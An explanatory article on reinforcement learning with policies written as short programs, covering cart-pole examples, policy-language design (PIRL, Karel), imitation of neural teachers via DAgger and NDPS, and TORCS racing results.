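# Reinforcement learning with policies written as programs

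## What a programmatic policy is and why it is hard to find

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Most current work stores the policy in a neural network, a large array of numbers (weights) that training adjusts. Programmatic reinforcement learning instead stores it in a program, usually a short one, written in a small language that a designer has defined for the task. People can read such a program and change individual lines, and a solver can sometimes prove that it never behaves in a specified way. However, good programs are much harder to find than good weights.

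### Balancing a pole, as a network and as a program

Cart-pole is the usual first example. A pole is hinged to a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent pushes the cart to keep the pole upright. In the version described on the *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, the agent observes four numbers at each step: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. It can push the cart left (action 0) or right (action 1), and every step brings a reward of 1. An episode, one run from start to finish, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed (200 in an older version). A policy's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, so the best possible return here is 500.

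A network for this task takes in the four numbers and puts out a preference for each action. Even a small one, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has 4,610 weights, and no single weight means anything by itself. Compare the whole of a policy that Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, found for the same task:

```
if (fold(+, h0) - peek(h3, -1)) > 0
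then 0
else 1
```

Here h0 holds the past readings of the cart's position, and h3 holds those of the pole's angular velocity. The operator fold adds up the last few positions, and peek with −1 returns the latest reading. So the program pushes left when the summed positions exceed the pole's latest angular velocity, and right otherwise. On the 200-step version of the task, which counts as solved at a score of 195, the better of two variants of their search scored 183.15 and a neural network scored 197.53.

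That gap has since closed. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, print a program with a single condition that reaches the full 500, as their network does. With x for position, v for velocity, θ for the angle and ω for the angular velocity, it runs:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*x - 2.1*v - 6.6*θ - 2.3*ω > 0
then Left
else Right
```

Anyone with a pencil can execute it. Put the cart at rest in the centre, with the pole leaning 0.05 radians to the left and turning left at 0.1 radians per second. The sum is −0.16 + 0.33 + 0.23 = 0.40, so the cart goes left, under the falling pole. (It is a tidy specimen: the method's final programs for this task had an average depth of 4.67.)

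Reading the two programs reveals a difference that nobody could find by looking at two lists of 4,610 weights. When the cart is to the right of centre, its position counts towards a push to the left in the older program and a push to the right in the newer one. The newer rule fits the physics better, though it sounds less sensible, because the cart can only come back safely if the pole first leans to the left, and a push to the right tips it that way.

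### The formal problem

Researchers model the environment as a decision process. Verma and colleagues use the partially observable kind, which consists of

- a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations;
- a probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a probability Z(o | s) of observing o in state s;
- a reward r(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

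The state is everything that bears on what happens next; the observation is what the agent gets to see of it. A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far, and a policy π maps each history to an action. Its expected return is

R(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where Rᵢ is the reward at step i and E averages over the chance in the environment. In cart-pole the four current readings already settle what a push will do, so a policy there can ignore the history and look only at the latest observation.

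What the programmatic version adds is a grammar, a finite set of rules that fixes which programs exist. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) it has the textbook form G = (V, Σ, R, S): placeholders V that still need filling in, symbols Σ that appear in finished programs, rewriting rules R, and a placeholder S to start from. A useful grammar can be tiny. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, get by with this much:

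```
E ::= h | if B then E1 else E2
B ::= (weighted sum of features) > 0
h ::= one of the available actions
```

Every program begins as a single placeholder, E. Replacing E with an action completes the program, while replacing it with an if-statement leaves a condition to choose and two more placeholders to fill. The program's syntax tree shows these replacements, each branching from the placeholder it filled, with actions at the leaves.

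Write ⟦G⟧ for the set of programs that the grammar allows. The problem, as Verma and colleagues state it, is then one line:

e* = arg max R(e), over all programs e in ⟦G⟧.

Finding a programmatic policy involves two searches, one for the shape of the tree and one for the numbers inside its conditions. ⟦G⟧ may also not contain a good policy. Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, describe the design of the language as a compromise between making it rich enough to express an optimal policy and keeping it simple enough to read, verify and learn. They found almost no theoretical results on how large optimal programs are, and gave some of the first, for navigation in two-dimensional grid worlds.

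### Why gradient descent does not apply directly

A small change to a neural network's weights causes a small change in the probabilities of its actions. Policy-gradient methods rely on this. They use sampled episodes to estimate which small change to all the weights would raise the return, make that change, and repeat. The text of a program can't be changed gradually in this way. Swapping Left and Right in the cart-pole program reverses every decision, and no program lies halfway between the two versions. The constants in a condition can vary continuously, but the condition is only ever true or false. In almost any given state, a slight change to a constant doesn't change the result, so the gradient with respect to that constant is zero.

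The remaining option is to search for a program, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. With two actions and ten possible conditions, the grammar above allows 40 programs with one if-statement, 1,600 with two, 80,000 with three and about 269 million with five. In practice, conditions contain real-valued weights, so each program structure also poses a continuous optimization problem. Verma (2021) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, that spaces like this usually call for combinatorial methods, which require more computation than gradient-based ones.

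Hill climbing, which alters part of a program and keeps the change if the return improves, works best when similar programs earn similar returns, but often they do not. Without a trained network to guide it, Verma and colleagues' search ran for twelve hours on the harder of two simulated racetracks and found no program that could finish the race. Hill climbing is also wasteful because, as Hu and colleagues point out in the DiPRL paper, it discards the step-by-step record of every episode it runs.

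A learning method can still use gradients if it replaces the yes-or-no test with the smooth function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and keeps many program shapes at once, each with a probability. The resulting mixture is differentiable, but it is not a program, so one has to be extracted from it at the end. Hu and colleagues measured how much performance this step loses on DoorKey, a grid puzzle in which the agent fetches a key to open a door. With an earlier method by Qiu and Zhu, the mixture scored 0.63 and the program extracted from it scored 0.32, which further training raised to 0.66. Their analysis attributes the loss to the probability of the discarded shapes multiplied by how much better those shapes were than the ones kept. DiPRL pushes that probability towards zero during training, and its programs scored 0.95. All of these scores are averages over only three runs.

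### Copying a teacher

Another approach is to train a network first, by ordinary means, and then look for a program that imitates it, instead of optimising the program's return directly. The network is the teacher, which many papers call the oracle, and the program is the student. This is imitation learning, in which the student learns to predict the teacher's action from examples of states labelled with the action the teacher takes. The student gets feedback on every state, whereas return gives one number for a whole episode.

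The simplest method records the teacher's runs and fits the student to them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how this goes wrong. A good cart-pole teacher keeps the pole nearly upright, so its runs contain hardly any states in which the pole leans badly. When a small mistake by the student makes the pole lean further than it ever did in the data, the student has no example to follow, and its next mistake makes the lean worse. If the student errs with probability ε on the teacher's states, its extra penalty over an episode of T steps can reach T²ε. For 500 steps and an error rate of one in ten thousand, that is 25, compared with 0.05 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

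Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), gets its examples from the states where the student actually ends up:

1. Run the teacher, and record each state with the action that the teacher took.
2. Fit a student to the record.
3. Run the student and note the states that it reaches, mistakes included.
4. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the record.
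5. Fit a new student to the whole record and go back to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the algorithm keeps the student that does best on validation. Ross and colleagues also let the teacher share control in later rounds, but the plain version above often did best in practice. The algorithm suits programs because step 2 can use any fitting method, with or without gradients.

A student that errs at rate ε on the states it reaches itself collects at most uTε less reward than the teacher, where u is the most reward one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If u stays small, this shortfall grows with T rather than T². But Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) observe in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* that in cart-pole, a wrong action at a critical moment drops the pole and forfeits all the remaining reward, so u can grow in proportion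 to T and the bound becomes quadratic again. The proof that DAgger finds a good student also assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped error surface with a single lowest point. Decision trees do not have such a loss, so DAgger is a heuristic for them and for programs built from if-statements.

The heuristic seems hard to do without. When Verma and colleagues fitted programs only to the teacher's own laps, none of the programs could complete a lap on either track.

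### Readable policies and explained ones

Verma and colleagues replace a neural network with a program fitted to it, so the policy that takes the actions is interpretable by construction. Methods that explain a network after the fact leave the network choosing the actions. One such method traces a decision back to the inputs that influenced it most, and another generates typical inputs for a concept inside the network, but either account may be incomplete or wrong. Where the program and the network differ, the program is a separate policy with its own return to measure, rather than a faulty description of the network.

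The text of a programmatic policy states exactly how the agent chooses its actions, but it may still be too long for anybody to follow. Bastani and colleagues call their decision trees relatively small at under 1,000 nodes, which is reasonable because they wanted to prove properties of the trees, not read them. Verma and colleagues wanted people to be able to read their policies, but held in 2018 that interpretability is hard to demonstrate by experiment. Eight years later, the DiPRL paper still leaves a study with human readers to future work, and warns that readable syntax may lead people to trust a policy whose behaviour nobody has validated.

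### Where the idea came from

Shabadi and colleagues trace their version of the idea back to 1950, when Claude Shannon built a mechanical mouse that explored a maze and then ran straight to the exit. The relays under the board stored only the points at which to turn, not a direction for every square. Most of the later techniques came from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a specification such as pairs of inputs and outputs. Researchers in that field had already narrowed the search with grammars and with sketches, which fix the rough shape of a program in advance. Their specifications were logical, so a program either met them or did not. Verma and colleagues replaced these specifications with a quantity to maximise. Genetic programming had meanwhile evolved programs for decades by running them, keeping the best and mutating those, and some current methods still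 mutate syntax trees in much the same way.

Two papers from 2018 shaped the subject as it is now. Verma and colleagues introduced the PIRL framework and NDPS, a search method guided by a trained network, and used them to find short driving programs for a racing simulator. Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER, which turns a network into a decision tree, a series of nested yes-or-no tests. Bastani and colleagues correctly noted that networks outperformed the PIRL programs even on cart-pole, where VIPER's tree earned a perfect reward.

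Since then, researchers have applied the approach to strategy games, robot control, traffic signals and internet congestion control. A system called LEAPS searches a learned space of programs to control Karel, a simple robot in a grid world. Hu and colleagues applied the approach to job-shop scheduling, which assigns jobs to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. They found a program with two conditions that switches between three rules of thumb from manufacturing, one of which is to take the shortest operation first. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) extends the approach to the game Craftax, using a language model during development but not when the programs run.

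In any domain, the designer first fixes the language, because no search can find a program outside it. The designer then searches for a program by imitating a neural network, using reward alone, or having a language model propose candidates. Once the program is finished, a solver can try to prove properties of it, and people can try to read it. Researchers then have to run it in conditions that training did not include, measure how much less return it earns than a neural network, and check whether the method still works on larger problems.

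## Designing the language in which policies are written

The designer of a policy language decides what a program can observe, which operations it can apply, whether it can store information between actions, whether it runs from the beginning at every step or once over the whole episode, and how long it can be. Each of these decisions excludes some programs from the search, and may exclude the ones that perform well.

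### Observations, operations, memory and length

A policy written as a program usually gets a few named readings instead of the whole image a neural network can take in, because each additional reading multiplies the number of candidate programs. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one language for 14 games of movement in continuous space, from mowing a lawn to football. The language's main sensor is `raydist`, the distance a ray travels from the character in a given direction before it hits something. Most game engines can already cast such rays, so the programs are easy to move between engines. Gumin and colleagues also wanted characters to act only on what they could observe, since players notice when a character reacts to something hidden from it.

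Arithmetic, comparisons and if-statements are enough for many tasks, but a more powerful operation can make a program much shorter. In the same language, `(maxDirection (raydist #0))` tries directions in place of `#0` and returns the one in which the ray travels farthest. Without `maxDirection`, the program would have to compare directions one at a time.

A larger set of operations also gives more ways to write the same policy, and the search wastes time on the duplicates. Gumin and colleagues therefore ban dozens of patterns, such as `(if (not B) A C)`, which does the same as `(if B C A)`. Their toy grammar, E ::= x | f(E, E), shows the effect. By their formula, it allows 677 expressions up to five levels deep, and banning f as the second argument of another f leaves five. Some of their bans reduce expressiveness. For instance, they don't let a program measure distance from an object that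 a character is holding, because the distance from the character is usually close enough.

These programs have no internal state, so they store nothing between actions. Gumin and colleagues print one for getting past obstacles. It heads straight for the goal if the way looks open, and otherwise picks the direction that best combines a long ray with a heading towards the goal. It can get out of narrow dead ends but may stay stuck in wide ones, because the directions that look best from inside don't lead out and it has no record of having tried them.

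A program without internal state starts again from its first line at every step. A program can instead start once, at the beginning of the episode, pause at each action while the environment carries it out, and then continue from the same place. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, write such a policy as a function π: O × H → A × H, which takes an observation and an internal state and returns an action and the next internal state. Here the internal state is the point at which execution stopped.

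Limiting the length of programs keeps the search manageable and the result readable. Verma and colleagues allowed at most five nested if-statements, and when two programs had lap times within a second of each other, they kept the one with fewer if-statements. In DiPRL, Hu and colleagues restrict the shape of programs instead. They allow only a single action after `then`, so a program is a chain of tests rather than a branching tree. This restriction reduces the 269 million programs with five if-statements counted earlier to 6.4 million.

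A tight limit on the size of a policy sometimes worsens its performance only slightly. In an example from *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025), an agent has to reach an exit. The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a decision tree of depth 4, which can hold up to 15 tests. With a tree of depth 2, which can hold at most three tests, the agent takes 13.3 steps on average.

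### PIRL's language and its racing sketch

The PIRL language of Verma and colleagues has five kinds of expression:

```
E ::= c | x | ⊕(E1, ..., Ek) | peek(x, i) | fold(f, x)
```

Here c is a numerical constant, x is a variable (usually a history of readings), and ⊕ is any basic operator, such as + or >. As in the cart-pole program, peek reads one entry of a history (index −2 is the entry before the latest) and fold combines several. The combining function f is itself written in the language. If f is addition, folding the readings 2, 3 and 5 starting from 0 gives 5 + (3 + (2 + 0)) = 10. A type system rejects nonsensical programs, such as one that reads the tenth entry of a history with only nine. Verma and colleagues kept the set of operations small and free of side effects so that there would be few ways to write each computation.

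"Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning" (PIRL) describes its policies as "memoryful", while Carvalho and colleagues class them with decision trees as programs without internal state. Both descriptions are fair, because a PIRL program can look back at stored readings but can't save a value it has computed for later use. In the racing experiments, fold uses only the last five readings.

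The full language is still too large to search, so Verma and colleagues give the synthesizer a sketch, a grammar restricted to suit the task. Their main task was driving in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, where a policy reads 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering. Without a sketch, the synthesizer timed out on both racetracks. The researchers already knew that switching between PID controllers would produce reasonable driving, but not which constants the controllers needed or when to switch.

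A PID controller is a standard engineering formula for holding a quantity at a target. It sums three terms computed from the error, which is the target minus the current reading, and each term is multiplied by its own constant. In a car's cruise control, the proportional term uses the current error and presses the pedal harder the further the car is below its set speed. The integral term sums recent errors, so it builds up when a hill keeps the car slow. The derivative term uses the change in the error since the last reading and eases the pedal off when the speed is already climbing fast.

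The sketch combines these terms as follows, with ε for the target and h for a sensor's history:

```
P ::= peek((ε - h), -1)
I ::= fold(+, ε - h)
D ::= peek(h, -2) - peek(h, -1)
C ::= c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
B ::= c0 + c1*peek(h1, -1) + ... + ck*peek(hm, -1) > 0
      | B1 or B2 | B1 and B2
E ::= C | if B then E1 else E2
```

Every program in this grammar is either one PID controller or a set of if-statements that choose between several. For acceleration on Aalborg, the harder track, the search returned this program (sensor names shortened):

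```
if (0.001 - peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0) and (0.001 + peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0)
then 3.97*peek((0.44 - RPM), -1) + 0.01*fold(+, (0.44 - RPM))
     + 48.79*(peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
else 3.97*peek((0.40 - RPM), -1) + 0.01*fold(+, (0.40 - RPM))
     + 48.79*(peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
```

TrackPos is the car's position relative to the centre line and RPM is its engine speed, both on a reduced scale. The other 27 sensors do not appear. Suppose the car is exactly centred, so that both conditions hold and the target is 0.44. The output then works out by hand:

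| Term | RPM steady at 0.40 for five readings | RPM just risen from 0.40 to 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3.97 × 0.04 = 0.159 | 3.97 × 0.03 = 0.119 |
| Integral | 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 | 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.002 |
| Derivative | 48.79 × 0 = 0 | 48.79 × (−0.01) = −0.488 |
| Output | about 0.16 | about −0.37 |

The engine is below its target in both cases, yet the small rise turns a push into a negative output. The derivative term is so heavily weighted that a rise of about 0.003 in one step is enough to cancel the push. (The simulator clips the output to the range it accepts.)

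The two branches differ only in their target, which is 0.44 in one and 0.40 in the other. Lowering the target by 0.04 always lowers the output by 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 5 × 0.04, or about 0.16. So the if-statement only adds about 0.16 to the acceleration when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line. If TrackPos runs from −1 to 1, as Verma and colleagues assume in their proofs, that strip is a thousandth of the range, and the car is presumably outside it most of the time.

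Most of the driving skill seems to come from the PID formula. When Verma and colleagues banned if-statements, the best program took 2:45.13 per lap on Aalborg instead of 2:38.87. On the easier track, it was 0.04 seconds slower. The steering program that accompanies the one above is a single PID controller that holds TrackPos at zero, with no if-statements.

### The Karel language

Karel began as a language for teaching programming, in which a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, used a version of it for LEAPS, and Carvalho and colleagues give the whole grammar:

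```
ρ ::= DEF run m( s m)
s ::= WHILE c( b c) w( s w) | IF c( b c) i( s i)
      | IFELSE c( b c) i( s i) ELSE e( s e)
      | REPEAT R=n r( s r) | s; s | a
b ::= h | not( h )
n ::= 0, 1, ..., 19
h ::= frontIsClear | leftIsClear | rightIsClear
      | markersPresent | noMarkersPresent
a ::= move | turnLeft | turnRight | putMarker | pickMarker
```

The letters next to the brackets only pair each opening bracket with its closing one. The program can use the five perceptions to check whether there is a wall directly in front of the robot, to its left or to its right, and whether there are markers on the robot's own square, but it gets no coordinates or map. The language has no variables, and a program cannot define subroutines.

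Carvalho and colleagues' example program takes nine steps to derive from the placeholder ρ:

```
1. ρ → DEF run...       DEF run m( s m)
2. s → IF...            DEF run m( IF c( b c) i( s i) m)
3. b → h                DEF run m( IF c( h c) i( s i) m)
4. h → markersPresent   DEF run m( IF c( markersPresent c) i( s i) m)
5. s → s; s             DEF run m( IF c( markersPresent c) i( s; s i) m)
6. s → a                DEF run m( IF c( markersPresent c) i( a; s i) m)
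7. a → pickMarker       DEF run m( IF c( markersPresent c) i( pickMarker; s i) m)
8. s → a                DEF run m( IF c( markersPresent c) i( pickMarker; a i) m)
9. a → move             DEF run m( IF c( markersPresent c) i( pickMarker; move i) m)
```

If the robot is standing on a marker, it picks the marker up and moves one square, and then the program ends. Otherwise the program ends immediately. With WHILE instead of IF at step 2, the robot follows a trail of single markers and collects each one until it reaches a square without any.

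A Karel program runs once per episode, so the robot's next action can depend on the order of the program's statements as well as on what the robot perceives. Researchers also limit the size of programs. Trivedi and colleagues trained LEAPS on random programs with at most 44 tokens (words and brackets) and an average of 17.9. Carvalho and colleagues cap the height of the syntax tree and the number of times a program can use the rule s; s.

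### What trees, state machines and loops can express

In StairClimber, one of the Karel tasks, the robot has to climb a staircase to a marker. Four actions take it up one step, and a loop repeats them:

```
WHILE c( noMarkersPresent c) w( turnLeft; move; turnRight; move w)
```

A decision tree that sees only the current perceptions can't do this. Take a staircase of solid blocks that rises to the right, with open space above it, and a robot partway up:

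| Where the robot is | Front clear | Left clear | Right clear | Action needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the next step | no | yes | no | turnLeft |
| Same square, facing up | yes | yes | no | move |
| One square higher, facing up | yes | yes | yes | turnRight |
| Same square, facing right | yes | yes | yes | move |

The last two rows have identical readings but need different actions. A tree that chooses `move` in both sends the robot straight up into the air, and one that chooses `turnRight` leaves it spinning on the spot.

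Trivedi and colleagues tested this with VIPER's trees, which scored 0.02 on StairClimber, while LEAPS scored a perfect 1.00. The trees' low score may partly reflect the neural teacher they copy, since they can't be expected to beat it. On FourCorner, where the robot collects a marker from each corner and two nested loops are enough, VIPER scored 0.40 and LEAPS 0.45, but the standard deviations were about 0.4, so these scores are no evidence of a difference.

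Very little memory is enough to climb the stairs. If the tree can also see the robot's last action, it can turn right after a `move` and move after a `turnRight`. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, gave a simple neural network the five perceptions and its last action, and it scored 1.00 on StairClimber. (They argue that such sparse observations also help networks generalize.)

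A finite-state machine has a more general memory. Rajabpour and colleagues define it by a set of modes M with a starting mode m₀, some modes in which the policy stops, a function δ that gives the next mode from the current mode and state, and a function α that gives the action. Their example, adapted from earlier work, drives a car out of a parking space. In mode m₁ the car goes forward and steers left. When the gap to the car in front shrinks to 0.30 or less, the machine switches to m₂, in which the car reverses and steers right. The machine alternates between the two until the car can clear the one in front, then switches to m₃ to straighten up. Each mode has one fixed action, and the conditions for switching compare single readings with constants. (Inala and colleagues, who developed the method, learn the machine from a teacher that plans sequences of actions.)

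State machines grow quickly because any mode may need a transition to any other, so ten modes can have 90 transitions. Trivedi and colleagues cite this growth as a reason to prefer programs with loops. In principle, a large enough state machine can do anything that Karel's loops can. A Karel program has no variables, so its only memory is its current place in the text and the progress of each REPEAT, and every combination of these could be a mode. Loops only make the policy much shorter to write. Two nested REPEATs of 19 around a single `move` fit on one line, but a machine with a fixed action in each mode would need 361 modes to count the same moves.

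Some tasks need memory that grows with the problem. For example, to find the shortest path through a sparse maze while sensing only the neighbouring squares, an agent has to remember which squares it has visited. Rajabpour and colleagues note that standard algorithms do this with a stack or a queue. They had a language model write policies in Python, which has both, and the model wrote breadth-first search. This solved the maze only because the test let the agent jump between distant squares, so the result is better evidence of what Python can express than of how a robot should explore.

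### Which programs suffice for optimal play

Shabadi and colleagues ask how rich a language must be to be certain to contain an optimal policy, and how long the optimal program then is. They answer both questions for one family of grid worlds. Each world is a square divided into convex regions, and each region allows movement only in certain directions, built from left, right, up and down. One move takes the agent in a straight line within a region. The worlds are deterministic, and an optimal policy reaches the target region in the fewest moves, regardless of distance.

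In the simplest candidate language, a program assigns one action to each region. This works on a map of five regions where the path spirals inwards to the target. It fails on another map because the shortest path crosses a triangle in the middle twice, first to the right and then to the left.

Shabadi and colleagues designed a language that attaches instructions to the borders between regions. A program is a series of loops of the form `Do P Until(e)`, in which the agent follows the instructions in P until it reaches border e. Each instruction specifies a stretch of border to start from, a stretch to aim for, an endpoint to land as close to as possible, and alternatives in case the agent can't get there.

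They prove that whenever the agent can reach the target, this language contains an optimal program whose size grows at most with the fourth power of the number of regions. With n regions there are at most n² borders, and the program needs at most one loop for each. The m-th loop needs at most 12m instructions, so the total is at most 12(1 + 2 + … + n²), which grows as n⁴. For five regions, the bound is 3,900 instructions. The bound can be very loose, since the program they give for the spiral has one loop with five targets.

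Memory serves a different purpose here than on the Karel stairs: it supports loops that make the program short. An agent in these worlds knows its exact coordinates, and the shortest paths in the proof never pass through the same point twice, so a table listing a move for every point would also be optimal, though longer.

The result assumes that the coordinates of a border segment take constant space, which Shabadi and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. It also covers only two dimensions. In three dimensions, no algorithm can decide in general whether the target is reachable. The programs also refer to coordinates on one particular map. It is an open question whether much shorter programs could come close to optimal, though the depth-2 tree that loses only half a step suggests that some can.

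### Knowledge built into the language

Much of what a finished policy appears to know was in the language before the search began. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *KnowPC*, wrote a language for Overcooked, a game in which two chefs make and deliver onion soup. The game has six actions: four directions, waiting, and interacting with whatever is in front of the chef. Programs in the language never use these directly. They are lists of rules built from 13 conditions and nine high-level actions, and a rule might read:

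```
if HoldOnion and ExIdlePot then GoIntIdlePot
```

Under this rule, a chef who is holding an onion and can reach a pot that needs onions walks to the nearest such pot and uses it. The search doesn't have to discover how to walk around a kitchen, because `GoIntIdlePot` already does that. Gu and colleagues also left out any condition about the partner, reasoning that the partner's behaviour shows up in the state of the pots and counters. In the scheduling work by Hu and colleagues, the actions are established rules of thumb and the observations are concepts that a human planner would recognise.

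Trivedi and colleagues object that PIRL's templates severely restrict the programs and that someone has to design new templates for every task. Karel avoids templates but relies on built-in perceptions, and they acknowledge that perceptions such as `frontIsClear` can be hard to provide on a real robot.

The knowledge built into a language can help in one game and hurt in another. In the Dodgeball game of Gumin and colleagues, a character has to pick up a ball, throw it and hit a moving target before it earns any reward. PPO, a policy-gradient method, scored 0 after 100 million frames of training, whereas a plain search over programs scored 12. The language has words for the ball and the target, so many candidate programs do something with both. In ButtonCats, PPO did better, scoring 157 against 24 for the best program. Both had learned to circle a button and keep pressing it, but the language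 prevents a program from pressing as often as PPO's network does, so more searching wouldn't have closed the gap.

In other cases a good program exists and the search misses it. Harvester, another Karel task, asks the robot to collect a marker from every square. Trivedi and colleagues wrote a program by hand that solves it, but LEAPS scored 0.45, against 0.90 for a neural network that sees the whole grid. They explain that this program is longer and more complex than most of the programs LEAPS was trained on.

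A mediocre program doesn't reveal whether the language lacks a good one or the search failed to find it. The language has to grow in the first case but may have to shrink in the second. On Harvester, the handwritten solution made it possible to tell which problem it was. On ButtonCats, Gumin and colleagues found out by training a network without the restriction and watching how it played.

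## Fitting a program to a trained neural network

Verma and colleagues found their racing programs with Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), which looks for a program whose actions come close to those of a trained network.

### The search, step by step

For a racetrack, NDPS works like this:

1. Train a network to drive the track, using ordinary deep reinforcement learning. This is the teacher.
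2. Let the network drive one lap, and record the sensor readings and its action at every time step.
3. Generate a pool of templates from the sketch, which are programs with blanks where the numbers go. Fill in the blanks so that each program imitates the record as closely as possible. Drive the best imitators on the track and keep the one with the highest return.
4. Let the current program drive a lap, ask the network what it would have done at each point, and add the answers to the record.
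5. Generate templates that resemble the current program, shorter ones first, and fit their numbers to the whole record. The closest imitator becomes the new program.
6. Drive a lap with the new program. If the return has gone up, go back to step 4. Otherwise stop and output the previous program.

According to Verma's thesis, the generator in step 3 writes random programs that the grammar allows, picks their sensors at random and favours programs with few numbers. In step 5, NDPS replaces the numbers in the current program with blanks, deletes some of its parts and generates new ones by the rules of the sketch. This can turn a single PID controller into an if-statement with two controllers, or the reverse.

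The loop is DAgger with a program as the student, except that return picks the starting program and decides when to stop. (Rajabpour and colleagues describe the local search as optimizing a mixture of agreement and return, but in the original pseudocode, step 5 looks at agreement alone.) The quantity that step 5 minimizes is

d(e_N, e) = Σ ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖, summed over all histories h in the record,

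where e_N is the network, e is the program and ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance between their two actions. Take the two cases worked out earlier, in which the Aalborg program's acceleration came to 0.16 and −0.37. If the network's outputs were 0.30 and −0.10, the distance would be 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41.

This distance is easier to optimize than return, partly because it gives feedback on every state. A program that brakes slightly late at one corner may crash and lose the reward for the rest of the lap, however well it drives elsewhere, but a bad action in one state doesn't change the other terms of the distance. Computing the distance also requires no driving, because the record already contains the readings and the network's outputs. The distance also changes gradually with the constants of a PID controller. However, it counts every state equally, so an error on a straight matters as much as the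 same error before a sharp bend.

### Fitting the numbers by Bayesian optimization

Small changes to the constants in a condition usually don't affect the distance or the return. Verma and colleagues therefore fit the constants by Bayesian optimization, a method for minimizing functions that have no usable gradient and take a lot of computation to evaluate.

Bayesian optimization tries a few settings of the numbers in the program and measures how far the program's actions are from the network's under each. It then fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts this distance for every untried setting and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It tries the most promising setting next, refits the model with the new result, and repeats until time runs out.

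A common measure of promise is the expected improvement,

EI(θ) = E[max(0, c_best − c(θ))],

where θ is a setting of the numbers, c(θ) is its cost and c_best is the lowest cost so far. Suppose the lowest cost so far is 1.0. A setting with a predicted cost of 0.9 and almost no uncertainty has an expected improvement of 0.10. Another with a predicted cost of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has one of about 0.15, so the method tries that one next, although it will more likely than not turn out worse than 1.0. This keeps the search from settling too early on the first good region it comes across.

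### Lap times and ablations

Verma and colleagues tested NDPS in the practice mode of TORCS, which leaves out race strategy such as pit stops. The simulator offers up to 89 sensors, of which the agents used 29. The teacher was a network with three layers of 600 nodes and some smaller ones. It learned by DDPG, a policy-gradient method for continuous actions. The reward at each step, in the form that Rajabpour and colleagues give, is

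V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. It pays for speed along the track and charges for sliding sideways and straying from the centre.

The researchers fitted separate programs for two tracks, CG-Speedway-1 and the harder Aalborg, with a twelve-hour limit. They also removed one part of the method at a time. Lap times in the table are averages over a three-lap race, and rewards are averages per time step.

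| Agent | CG-Speedway-1: lap | Reward | Aalborg: lap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 118.39 | 1:49.66 | 71.23 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 115.32 | 2:38.87 | 54.91 |
| NDPS without if-statements | 1:01.60 | 115.25 | 2:45.13 | 52.81 |
| NDPS without the teacher | 2:07.09 | 58.72 | timed out | – |
| NDPS without added states | timed out | – | timed out | – |
| NDPS without the sketch | timed out | – | timed out | – |

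The NDPS program is 13% slower than its teacher on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg. Without the teacher, the search still found a program that could finish the easier track, but its lap took more than twice as long.

The if-statements matter far less. On Aalborg, a single PID controller is about 55 seconds slower than the network, and allowing if-statements reduces the gap by only six seconds. Even that gain may come from better constants rather than from the if-statement, which presumably seldom takes effect. On CG-Speedway-1, where the lap times with and without if-statements are almost equal, NDPS should have returned the plain controller because it prefers fewer if-statements. The acceleration program that Verma and colleagues print for that track has an if-statement anyway, so the search presumably never tried a plain controller with equally good constants.

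The constants in the published programs show what the search did find:

| Program | Target | Proportional | Integral | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, CG-Speedway-1 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 46.51 |
| Steering, Aalborg | 0 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 49.98 |
| Acceleration, CG-Speedway-1 | 0.60 or 0.64 | 0.95 | 5.02 | 43.89 |
| Acceleration, Aalborg | 0.40 or 0.44 | 3.97 | 0.01 | 48.79 |

The two steering programs are almost the same. The clearest difference between the programs for the two tracks is the target engine speed, which is about 50% higher on the easier track. So the search mostly found how fast to drive on each track, and the sketch supplied most of the rest of each program.

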